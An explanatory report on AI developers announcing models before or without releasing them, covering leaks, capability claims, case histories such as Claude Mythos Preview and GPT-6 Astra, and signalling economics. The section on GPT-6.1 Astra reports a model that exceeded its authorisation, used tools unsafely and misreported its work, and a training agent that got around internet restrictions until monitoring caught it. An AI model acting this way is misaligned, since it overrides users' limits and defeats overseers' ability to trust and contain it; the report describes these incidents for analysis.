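# Announcing AI models without releasing them: what developers gain from investors, recruits and rivals

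## What does it mean to announce a model without releasing it?

An AI developer announces a model without releasing it when it tells the public what the model can do but does not let people use it. Economists have long studied a similar practice called preannouncement, in which a firm announces a product before customers can buy it. AI differs in that some of the models developers describe never go on sale, and the developer may still be using them every day for its own work.

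The main developers for this subject are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. Each builds large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the model produces useful text or code. The developer then decides who may run it.

### From training to release

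Outsiders seldom know what a developer is training, and most of what circulates on the subject is rumour. Companies occasionally volunteer details. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) collects several, including OpenAI's disclosure that its researchers used Codex, its coding tool, to monitor and debug the training run for new versions of Codex.

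That is already internal deployment, which means that a developer uses a model for its own work, whether or not outsiders can also use it. A more recent example is GPT-6.2 Sol, a model for everyday tasks that went on sale in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, many of the company's employees use it as their default model.

Researchers disagree about what counts as "internal deployment". In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues reserved the term for systems that only the developer can use. Charnock and colleagues object that this excludes models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as generating training data, but are also available to customers. They include any model that a developer uses for such "privileged tasks". *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) defines the term more loosely, to cover any model that a provider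 makes available within its own organisation. The looser definition suits this report because a developer benefits from using a strong model internally whether or not it also sells that model.

Under limited access, only chosen partners or testers can use a model. Anthropic made Claude Mythos 5.2 available this way on 9 November 2026. CIOL's *Anthropic Upgrades Claude Fable and Mythos Models With Faster Coding, Lower Costs* (2026) reported that only organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research that pass Anthropic's checks can use it.

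A model is released when the general public, or any paying customer, can use it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its most capable model on sale, on 17 November 2026. That day, ChatGPT subscribers on several plans could use it, and so could programmers through OpenAI's API, which lets other software send requests to a model.

An unreleased model is one the public cannot use or buy, though partners or the developer's own staff may use it heavily. In April 2024 LMSYS, a group that let the public compare chatbots, used much the same definition, counting a model as unreleased if its weights were not open and no public API or service offered it (quoted in Willison, 2024). LMSYS also let developers test unreleased models on its users under hidden names, so those users, unusually, could try models that had not been announced.

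A developer can release one version of a model and withhold another. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which runs on the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5.2, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Fable blocks high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology and passes them to an older model. Anthropic has released most of what the model can do and kept back the part it considers riskiest. It adopted this arrangement in June 2026, two months after announcing an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, for selected partners only.

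### What an outsider can check

A capability claim is any public statement, demonstration or result about what a model can do. These forms differ a good deal in how much an outsider can verify without using the model.

The most common kind of announcement without release is the benchmark preview, in which a developer publishes a model's scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, before outsiders can run the model. Readers can study the published test conditions but cannot repeat the test. Those conditions matter even when comparing models that are already on sale. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points above Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at about 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) listed the test conditions. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's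 covered 113 because the leaderboard had dropped nine in which a fallback model stepped in. OpenAI also set Fable to its maximum reasoning effort and Astra to a setting labelled "xhigh", which matters especially for the cost figure.

Customers could already use both models, so outsiders could run other tests. On the general index of Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluation firm, Fable 5.2 came first with 65 points, followed by Astra with 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). This does not contradict OpenAI's result, since the tests measure different things, but a reader who had only OpenAI's figure would have ranked the two models the other way round.

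For an unreleased model, that second number exists only if the developer allows a third-party evaluation, which is a test by an outside body. Charnock and colleagues note that in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access to their most capable internal models for a risk assessment. Without such an evaluation, readers depend on the developer's candour. For example, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.2 found 10.2% more software vulnerabilities than its cheaper Opus 5.5 on an internal test. It added in a footnote that the two were roughly level on its other evaluations, which outsiders could not have inferred from the 10.2% figure.

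In a staged demonstration, the developer picks a task and shows what the model produced. An Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build an operating system from an empty folder, and more than 1,000 copies of the model worked on it for eight days. The result boots on a laptop. Anyone with the files could confirm this, but could not tell from them how many earlier attempts had failed or how often the engineer stepped in.

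A live demonstration shows outsiders more than a developer's own account of a test. In 2025 Anthropic streamed an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, trying and failing to finish the video game Pokémon Red. Viewers could also see its harness, the software that sets a model's tools, memory and number of attempts during a test. The harness included an overlay that Sonnet needed to make sense of the screen. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* reported that Fable 5 later beat a remake of the game with a "minimal, vision-only harness", but this was Anthropic's description of its own test.

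Competition results avoid the problem of hand-picked tasks, because the organisers of a contest such as the International Mathematical Olympiad write new problems and a developer cannot choose ones that suit its model. Organisers can confirm a score that they awarded, but if the developer tested its model in private, outsiders can only read whatever answers it publishes. Either way, outsiders do not learn how much computing power the model used to produce the answers.

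Outsiders can sometimes check a scientific result without access to the model that produced it. Anthropic said that 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof step by step. Anyone with the file can run that check, but it cannot confirm how fast the agents worked. Anthropic said they took 30 hours, against 11 days for an earlier research version of Claude, and outsiders have only its word for both figures. Most results cannot be checked by computer in this way. Anthropic also said that Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems in theoretical physics, and a physicist has to read and judge those arguments.

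A limited-access programme gives some people outside the developer first-hand knowledge of the model. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it named partners, including Apple and NVIDIA, that could use the model to find flaws in their own software. Outsiders can ask the partners what they found and look at the repairs. But Anthropic chose the partners, and everyone else depends on what it and the partners decide to publish. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, complained that the announcement used vague language and lacked the metrics needed to verify it, according to *Claude Mythos Probably Isn't What You Think It Is*, an article in Planet Earth & Beyond, a newsletter hostile to Anthropic.

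That leaves the executive's remark, which listeners cannot check on the day. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker can make at no expense and a listener cannot verify. Company statements about plans are also cheap talk. Early in June 2026, Anthropic said it was working as fast as it could to bring a model of Mythos's ability to the public. It released Fable 5 about a week later, so the statement was true, but a listener could not have known whether to expect a week or a year.

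### Leaks and the rumour trade

A leak reaches the public without the developer's name on it. Someone at the company may have leaked it on purpose, the company may have left a trace by mistake, or an outsider may have made it up.

By August 2026, leaks about coming models were reaching an audience by a regular route, according to Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums*. An account on X called "leo", with more than 34,000 followers, posts a clue, and Kim Isenberg, who posts as "Chubby" to more than 130,000, passes it on. Writers, investors and chief executives add guesses, which news accounts repeat with siren emojis. Other accounts search for evidence. TestingCatalog posts traces of unreleased models and features, and Tibor Blaho finds such traces by reverse engineering.

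Some of these rumours turn out to be right. In August posters claimed that Anthropic was testing Fable 5.1 on some accounts, and Anthropic released it on 1 September. Outsiders have no way to check other rumours. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, theorised that Anthropic had finished training a "Mythos 2" and was using it to train a "Mythos 3". After an OpenAI employee posted about Codex, some readers tried to use numerology to work out when the first Astra model would arrive. People also bet on release dates. Someone spotted the name gpt-5.6 in Codex's logs in May 2026, and AIxploria's *GPT-5.6 Spotted in Codex Logs* (2026) later reported that bettors on Polymarket, a prediction market, were giving 89% odds of a public release before 30 June.

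The rumours of early November 2026 can be checked against what followed, because the companies released new models within weeks. Codex users had found an unfamiliar entry, gpt-6.2-astra, in their usage statistics. The Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức described a screenshot covering 26 October to 1 November in which one account had sent 80% of its requests to GPT-6 Astra and 19.8% to the new name, although the menu offered only the old one. TestingCatalog suspected that OpenAI was quietly testing the model on some users. On 3 November ITHome's *OpenAI 下一代 GPT-6.2 Astra 正灰度测试，Codex 用量统计中已单独列出* (2026) noted that OpenAI had confirmed none of this in its model catalogue, changelog or public announcements. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The entry was therefore genuine, but users could learn from it only the model's name and that it was probably running, not what it could do.

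The rumours about Anthropic were less accurate. On 13 October LiteLLM, an open-source tool, automatically added an entry for "claude-fable-5-5" after detecting the name in the catalogue of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The entry was soon removed because the model had not been confirmed. On 1 November an account posted a screenshot of hidden code from Anthropic's website with the label Mythos 5.5, and the label was gone by the next day. On 9 November Anthropic released version 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. The rumours were right that something was coming but wrong about the version number, unless 5.5 is still to come. Users had meanwhile shared work that they credited to Fable 5.5, including a 66-second film, but there was no independent evidence of which model had made it.

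One leak was a forgery. An anonymous uploader put a repository called "numbat" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and presented it as a checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) of Anthropic's next Mythos-class model. burner22, in *burner22/numbat*, described 772 files totalling 7.72 terabytes and argued that they were genuine because the codename matched one in an earlier leak of Anthropic's source code and the files were consistent with one another. The page recorded 5,846 downloads in a month. But Kiến Thức reported that anyone could regenerate the numbers in the files from the file names. Nobody could do that with the weights of a trained model, so the contents were most likely random. The uploader's technical proofs showed only that the files were consistent, which is easy to arrange for someone who writes all of them.

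Outsiders can rarely tell whether a leak was accidental or deliberate. A label that appears in a web page's code for a day and then disappears could be either. This ambiguity is useful to a developer that wants attention, because it can disown a leak but not a table of scores published under its own name.

### What release is for

Releasing a model brings in revenue. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens (short chunks of text) and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, and OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra. A model that is announced but not released doesn't earn this revenue, though partners with limited access may pay something.

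Releasing a model also brings feedback from users. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it admitted that the safeguards would sometimes stop harmless requests and promised to improve them. Version 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than version 5.1, and months of public use presumably helped. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that companies often fix problems once the public can see them, and that purely internal use puts them under no such pressure.

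Announcing a model also gives investors something to expect before there are sales figures to look at. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026, two weeks before it released Fable 5.2. Recruits may care less about sales than about working with the strongest models. A developer can offer them that by deploying a model internally, but the model can't attract candidates who haven't heard of it.

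Outsiders can measure a model's standing among its rivals only if they are able to test it. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Fable 5.2 passed it on some coding benchmarks, and Gemini 4 Carbon passed it on Artificial Analysis's index at a lower price. OpenAI had released a successor by mid-November.

A model can make its developer's staff much more productive even if the developer never releases or announces it. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its staff became four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview.

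Announcing a model without releasing it cannot produce sales or feedback from users. It might still bring investor confidence, appeal to recruits and standing among rivals, because these depend on what people believe about a company. An announcement supplies them by itself only if they don't depend on an expected release. If investors welcome an unreleased model because they expect it to be on sale by spring, their confidence rests on a release the developer still has to deliver. It is harder to tell whether announcing a model that people do not expect to be able to buy would still benefit a company enough to make it less eager to sell the model.

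## Which models were announced this way, and what became of them?

Developers eventually put most of the famous examples on sale, though often not in the form they first described. The table shows, for nine of these examples, the number of days from the developer's first public claim to the day when the general public, or any paying customer, could use the model. The dates for o3 and Google's AI co-mathematician come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models.

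| Model | First claim | Form of claim | Who had access at first | Days until release | Did the developer release the same model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version (OpenAI) | 14 Feb 2019 | Paper and sample texts | Anyone, but only to a much smaller version | 264 | Yes |
| Sora (OpenAI) | 15 Feb 2024 | Demonstration videos | Safety testers and chosen artists | 298 | No, a faster version |
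| o3 (OpenAI) | 20 Dec 2024 | Benchmark scores | Safety researchers who applied | 117 | No, a retuned version |
| Mathematical Olympiad model (OpenAI) | 19 July 2025 | Competition result | OpenAI staff | No release under its own name | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 7 Apr 2026 | System card and partner programme | About 50 organisations | 63, to Claude Fable 5 | No, a later model of the same class |
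| AI co-mathematician (Google) | 8 May 2026 | Research publication | No public access | Unreleased in Epoch AI's database | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 7 Aug 2026 | Risk warning and mathematical results | OpenAI staff and testers | 27 to chosen organisations; paying customers some days later | Yes, with its strongest hacking abilities restricted |
| Model behind the Navier–Stokes claim (OpenAI) | Sept 2026 | Mathematical proof | No public access | Unreleased on 6 Oct 2026 | – |
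| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | 28 Sept 2026 | Statement that OpenAI would not release it | OpenAI's internal testers | Never; GPT-6.2 Astra followed after 50 days | No, a successor |

The table includes these cases because they are famous, so it can't be used to estimate how often announced models are never released. Reporters may not cover a minor model that a developer announces and quietly drops, and a developer that keeps a model secret makes no claim that can be dated. Early announcement also seems to be unusual. Epoch records publication and release dates separately, and they are the same for GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and every Claude Opus model from 4.5 to 4.8.

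The waits between announcement and release get shorter, from nine or ten months for GPT-2 and Sora to nine weeks for the Mythos class and about a month for GPT-6 Astra. But five waits are too few to show a trend, and the average leaves out models that haven't been released. It would jump if OpenAI released its Olympiad model now. The waits also depend on the starting date. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and a leak exposed it on 26 March. The wait for Fable 5 was 105 days from the first date and 75 days from the second.

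The three models with neither a release nor a named successor are all mathematics systems, possibly because a proof or a contest answer has value even to readers who never use the model. If nobody can use a video generator, it soon starts to look like vaporware, the economists' term for a product that arrives very late or never. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 722 papers by its Navier–Stokes model but still had not released the model.

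### GPT-2, Sora and the Olympiad model

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 with a paper and samples of the model's writing, including a news story about unicorns. It held back the full model, which had 1.5 billion weights, because it feared that people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation. Anyone could download a version less than a tenth of the size. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full one on 5 November, when it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers from Brown University had trained and published a copy of about the same size.

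Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating GPT-2's danger to get attention, and Anthropic faced the same accusation seven years later. But OpenAI gave GPT-2 away, so it lost no sales by delaying the release. That makes GPT-2 a poor guide to what a company does when the model it is holding back could earn money.

Sora, which turns a written description into video, was a product from the start. OpenAI showed clips in February 2024 and gave access to safety testers and a number of artists, designers and film-makers. In November some of the artists opened the tool to everyone for a few hours to protest that OpenAI was using them for publicity. OpenAI released a faster version, Sora Turbo, to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 9 December. They could make clips of up to 20 seconds, compared with the minute OpenAI had advertised in February.

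OpenAI published o3's benchmark scores in December 2024 and released a smaller model, o3-mini, on 31 January 2025. It released o3 itself on 16 April, after retuning it for use in its products.

OpenAI's Olympiad model is the clearest case of a result announced without a product. In July 2025 OpenAI said that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI arranged the marking itself, using former medallists. It said that it did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months, and that GPT-5, which was coming soon, was a different model. It launched GPT-5 nineteen days after the Olympiad announcement, and customers who read both pieces of news could still easily have given GPT-5 some of the credit for the Olympiad result.

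### How Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview

The public first heard of Claude Mythos because Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. Fortune's Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that two security researchers found mostly discarded images and logos there, but also a draft blog post announcing a new model. Anthropic blamed human error. Its publishing software gives every uploaded file a public address unless someone changes the setting.

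In the draft, Anthropic called Mythos "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed" and said it scored much higher than Claude Opus 4.6, its best model on sale, in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Anthropic wrote that the model was expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. It also warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit software flaws far faster than defenders could fix them, and said it would give defenders early access as a head start. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reported that two versions of the draft were circulating, identical except that one called the model Mythos and the other Capybara, apparently because Anthropic was still choosing a name.

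The leak seems unlikely to have been deliberate. The same files exposed a private retreat for the heads of European companies and a document whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave, which a company staging a leak would probably have left out. Anthropic still benefited. When Nolan asked about the draft, a spokesperson confirmed that early customers were testing the model and called it a "step change". This put Anthropic's claim in the press twelve days before the launch, although the company had published no scores.

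Anthropic formally announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, along with its *System Card* (2026), a long report on the model's abilities and risks. It was the first system card Anthropic had published for a model it was not putting on general sale. The company said it was withholding the model mainly because of its hacking ability. In tests, Mythos Preview had found unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them without human guidance. This ability could help defenders repair software or help attackers break into it.

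Before letting staff use an early version widely, Anthropic had also spent 24 hours checking whether the model was likely to damage internal systems. It had not done this with any earlier model.

Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview, but said in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of commitments on catastrophic risk, did not require it to. It judged catastrophic risks to be low overall. It thought, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

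Partners got access through a programme for securing widely used software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could use the model. Anthropic allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity.

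Anthropic set a price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits, enough for 800 billion output tokens at that price, so partners may have paid very little at first. It pledged another $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software. Partners could reach the model through Anthropic's API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the systems needed to sell it were already in place on the day of the announcement.

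The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own test of Mythos Preview. The model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. This supports Anthropic's claim that the model could carry out long attacks on its own, but it does not establish that the model would succeed as often against a company whose security staff were watching for intruders.

Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Many of the new organisations maintain software that others rely on, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

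On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with extra safeguards. Customers who had wanted Mythos Preview got something close to it after nine weeks, but never the model itself. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a personal guide on mythos.one written after the September update, still lists Mythos Preview as open only to Glasswing partners.

### Was it caution, cost or marketing?

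Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, argued in April that Anthropic's caution was costing it a lot of money. Its revenue run rate had more than tripled in about three months with weaker models. He thought releasing Mythos would probably raise it to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and that Anthropic had decided the money was not worth the risk.

Critics replied that he had given no basis for the figure. They suspected that Anthropic was building excitement about a model it was not ready to sell, ahead of a share offering. Anthropic's defenders doubted this because of what the company had published. Companies do not usually try to win business customers by explaining how dangerous a product is, or by admitting training mistakes that outsiders would have struggled to find.

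Wiblin's figure turned out to be much too high. At $200 billion a year, nine weeks of sales would come to about $35 billion. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, an article from Barron's, put Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33 billion, and Fable 5 was on sale for almost four of those months. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, observed that growth slowed in the third quarter, the first full quarter with Fable 5 on the market. Anthropic still lost some revenue by waiting. Fable's safeguards, competition from OpenAI and a shortage of chips may all have held its sales down, and a less restricted model might have earned more.

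The less Anthropic gave up by waiting, the easier it is to believe that it had other reasons to wait. In April, a cautious company, a company short of computing capacity and a company looking for publicity would all have acted in much the same way, describing the model and giving access only to a few partners. Anthropic's later actions are better evidence for telling these three explanations apart.

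There is good evidence for the capacity explanation, some of it from Anthropic. The company wrote in the leaked draft that the model was expensive to run. In the system card, it said it was withholding the model "largely" because of the cybersecurity risk, which leaves room for another reason. Prices then fell quickly. The list price for partners was $25 and $125 per million tokens in April. Fable 5.1 cost $10 and $50 in September, according to mythos.one, and Fable 5.2 cost $8 and $40 by November. These are different models, and prices don't directly show what they cost to run, but Anthropic could sell this class of model in November for about a third of the April price, so it was probably expensive to serve in April.

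Anthropic also has $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, with about half due by 2030, according to Mint. Mowshowitz put the computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects Anthropic to need more. Because these contracts cover many years, they cannot show whether Anthropic was short of chips that spring. Determining that would require knowing how busy its machines were in April and what it cost to serve a typical Mythos request.

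A shortage of capacity alone does not explain the terms of access. A company facing one can raise the price or limit how much each customer buys. Anthropic set a high price, but it also offered up to $100 million of free use and barred partners from any work outside cybersecurity. Banning other uses does save capacity, but it is an odd way to do so because it turns away customers who would have paid $125 per million tokens for ordinary programming.

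Anthropic kept restricting the more dangerous version after the model became cheap, as it would if caution was the motive. It still sells Mythos 5.2 only to users it has vetted, at the same price it charges everyone else for Fable 5.2. A shortage of chips cannot explain this restriction, because the two versions use the same computing. This is the best evidence that Anthropic takes the hacking risk seriously, but it applies only to November. In April Anthropic was still developing the safeguards it wanted before a general release, so it may have been waiting for both safeguards and chips.

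Some evidence also supports the marketing explanation. The leaked files included plans for the chief executives' two-day retreat at an 18th-century manor in England. Nolan reported that guests would hear from policymakers and try unreleased Claude capabilities. Anthropic was therefore prepared to win over large corporate customers with models that nobody could buy. The system card also contains scores in competition mathematics and general knowledge, which are irrelevant to patching a web browser. But Anthropic usually publishes such scores, and the same document has a section on the model's "reckless actions", which few advertisers would include.

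The timing supports the critics' argument less than they thought. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that opens a share offering in the United States, came 202 days after the company announced Mythos Preview and 139 days after it released Fable 5. Investors reading the prospectus could therefore look at months of sales. The April announcement may have helped Anthropic with private investors before then.

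The critics were right that the model was not ready for general sale in April, as Anthropic itself had written in March. But Anthropic clearly could deliver a model of this class, so it was not advertising something imaginary. Minutes of the release decision would explain it better than any public document, especially if they recorded what Anthropic would have done with plenty of chips but no safeguards, or with good safeguards but too few chips.

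Until someone produces such records, the most likely explanation is that Anthropic had a model that was both risky and expensive to offer widely, and that it welcomed the attention. It still had reasons to sell, and it put a Mythos-class model on general sale within nine weeks.

### GPT-6 Astra arrives with a warning

OpenAI went through a similar sequence more quickly in August. On 7 August it told Axios that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, an upcoming model, had "critical" cyber capabilities. On OpenAI's scale, a model with "critical" capabilities may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was expanding its safety tests and had paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

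The same day, MacRumors (2026) reported that Astra had solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science for around $2,000, at the API rates of OpenAI's Sol model. So readers heard that the model might be dangerous and that it was brilliant and cheap. OpenAI may have had good reasons for publishing each claim, but together they gave Astra a reputation almost four weeks before launch, when nobody outside the company could try it.

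OpenAI paused a large training run and restarted it on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It continued to hold back some smaller experiments. It launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access would get the model first, and that ChatGPT's paying customers and API developers would get it "in the coming days". Only a small group of trusted testers would have its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities.

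Anthropic and OpenAI arrived at much the same arrangement within three months of each other. A company that can restrict a model's most worrying ability and still sell the model has much less reason to withhold it entirely.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is the only model in the table that a developer had scheduled for sale and then dropped. OpenAI had planned to put it into ChatGPT and Codex in October, but said on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had fallen short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it reported its work to the user (cited in Apexa Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

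Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that in some tests the model carried on with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when it was unsafe, or misreported what it had done. Jain said OpenAI had made progress on "laziness", a model's tendency to slacken when a task gets difficult, but that a model that keeps going is also more likely to go past what the user allowed.

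Only days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent in training had got around its internet restrictions on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said the agent was a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra, but the incident led it to halt training and some other work on its most capable models. The company was already under scrutiny when GPT-6.1 Astra ran into trouble.

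OpenAI had commercial as well as safety concerns. In *GPT-6 Astra*, it had launched the model as its "most aligned model", meaning the one that best does what people intend. It reported that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its target in 0% of cases on a test of whether a model oversteps its authority when a task is very hard or impossible, compared with 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards. Less than two months later, an update that behaved worse would have undone one of the model's main selling points.

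OpenAI also faced political and legal pressure. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Jain's explanation could still be true, but a company with no particular concern for safety might have made the same choice under this pressure.

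Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September did OpenAI little commercial harm because it had plenty of other models to sell. On 29 September, the day of its developer conference, it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as having "near-Astra intelligence" at one-fifth of Astra's price. It had introduced GPT-6 Sol and Luna a week earlier. It began offering GPT-6 to all ChatGPT users on 7 October and added GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale throughout.

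Anthropic launched its Sonnet 5.5 model on the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI kept the underlying model to train it further for later versions of GPT-6, so some of the work on Astra may have reached customers under another name.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after shelving its predecessor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. The new model was also cheaper. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reported that Sol's price stayed at $2 and $10 per million tokens. If GPT-6.1 Sol cost the same, and that was one-fifth of the earlier Astra's price, then Astra's price fell by a fifth, from $10 and $50 to $8 and $40.

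OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it objected to how the model behaved, but it was willing to sell a very powerful model once it was satisfied on that point. InfoCity reported that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity and was the first public OpenAI system to reach "high" for AI self-improvement, OpenAI's measure of how far a model can speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI went without one update for seven weeks while the previous version continued to earn money, so the episode is weak evidence of what it would do if it had to hold back its only strong model.

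## Why would anyone believe a claim about a model they cannot use?

Almost nobody who read about o3, Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra before release could try the model, and the developers had an interest in making it sound good. Many readers believed them anyway. They had some reason to, since exaggerating may hurt a developer later. How far to trust a claim depends on how likely outsiders are to discover a lie and how much the developer would then lose. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly for computers and software, and their theories conflict.

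### Cheap talk and costly signals

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel set out the standard theory of cheap talk in 1982. A speaker knows something that a listener has to act on, and can say anything without penalty. How much the listener learns depends on how far the two want the same thing. An engineer who warns a colleague that a model is bad at spreadsheets has no reason to lie. When interests differ somewhat, the speaker stays vague. *Vaporware* (Levy, 1996) describes the messages in this theory as imprecise but not false. When interests conflict outright, the listener does best to ignore the speaker.

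Economists call this last outcome a babbling equilibrium. In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. If nobody listens, the speaker has no reason to choose its words carefully, and if the words are arbitrary, nobody has a reason to listen. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2005) point out in *Strategic Product Pre-announcements in Markets with Network Effects* that cheap talk can always end this way, even when an outcome in which the words mean something is also possible.

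A developer wants customers and investors to think its model is strong whether or not it is, so its interests are close to outright conflict with theirs. To be believed, it needs to offer evidence beyond its own claims.

A costly signal can make a claim more believable. Michael Spence's example is education. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but if able people find it easier to get a degree, a degree is evidence of ability even if the graduate learned nothing useful. The degree has to be harder to get for the people the employer wants to avoid, not just hard for everyone. Economists call this requirement the single-crossing condition.

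Some capability claims would be hard to fake, such as OpenAI's claim that Astra had solved ten open problems. A developer with a weak model could have hired mathematicians to work on the same problems, but that would have taken a long time and might have failed. A correct proof is therefore good evidence of difficult work, though readers still have to take the developer's word for how much of it the model did alone.

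Limited access is also hard for a developer with a weak model to imitate, because it lets engineers at Apple and Google try the model and talk about it afterwards. Anthropic's usage credits for Mythos Preview are weaker evidence of quality. They cost Anthropic money only when partners used them, and partners would have left them unspent if the model had been poor, so a developer with a bad model could have made the same offer cheaply.

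Withholding a model is a poor signal of its ability because it is most expensive for developers with excellent models. A developer with a mediocre model gives up very little revenue by keeping it back, so it can easily do the same. People who already believe that the model would sell can reasonably treat the lost revenue as evidence of caution, but not as evidence that the model is good.

### Honest announcements can still tip a market

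Early work on preannouncement did not consider that firms might lie. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, studied goods with network effects, meaning goods that become more useful as more people use compatible ones. A better but incompatible product may fail because the first people to switch have few others to share it with. Or it may spread too fast and leave the people who already own the old product, its installed base, stranded.

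In such a market, an announcement can decide which product wins. Some buyers hear that a new product is coming and wait for it, so the old product's installed base stops growing and the new one faces a weaker competitor when it arrives. Waiting may suit those buyers, but it also affects people who already own the old product and later buyers who would have preferred it. Farrell and Saloner concluded that preannouncement could leave society better or worse off.

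There is some evidence that buyers wait for announced products. David Dranove and Neil Gandal (2003) found that the announcement of DIVX, a rival disc format to the DVD, slowed the adoption of DVDs.

Farrell and Saloner explained why a firm would want buyers to believe an announcement, but not why buyers should, because they assumed every announcement was true and everyone knew it. Their mechanism is also weaker for chatbots than for disc formats, since a user gains little when a neighbour uses the same chatbot. It may matter more for companies that build their own software around one developer's API.

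### What happens when firms can lie?

In a model by Levy, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, a firm can lie about its release date. Two firms sell nearly identical products with network effects. One will release an upgrade at date 3, 4 or 5, and only that firm knows which. Buyers will pay extra to join its network just before the upgrade arrives, so a firm with a late release date wants them to think the upgrade is coming sooner.

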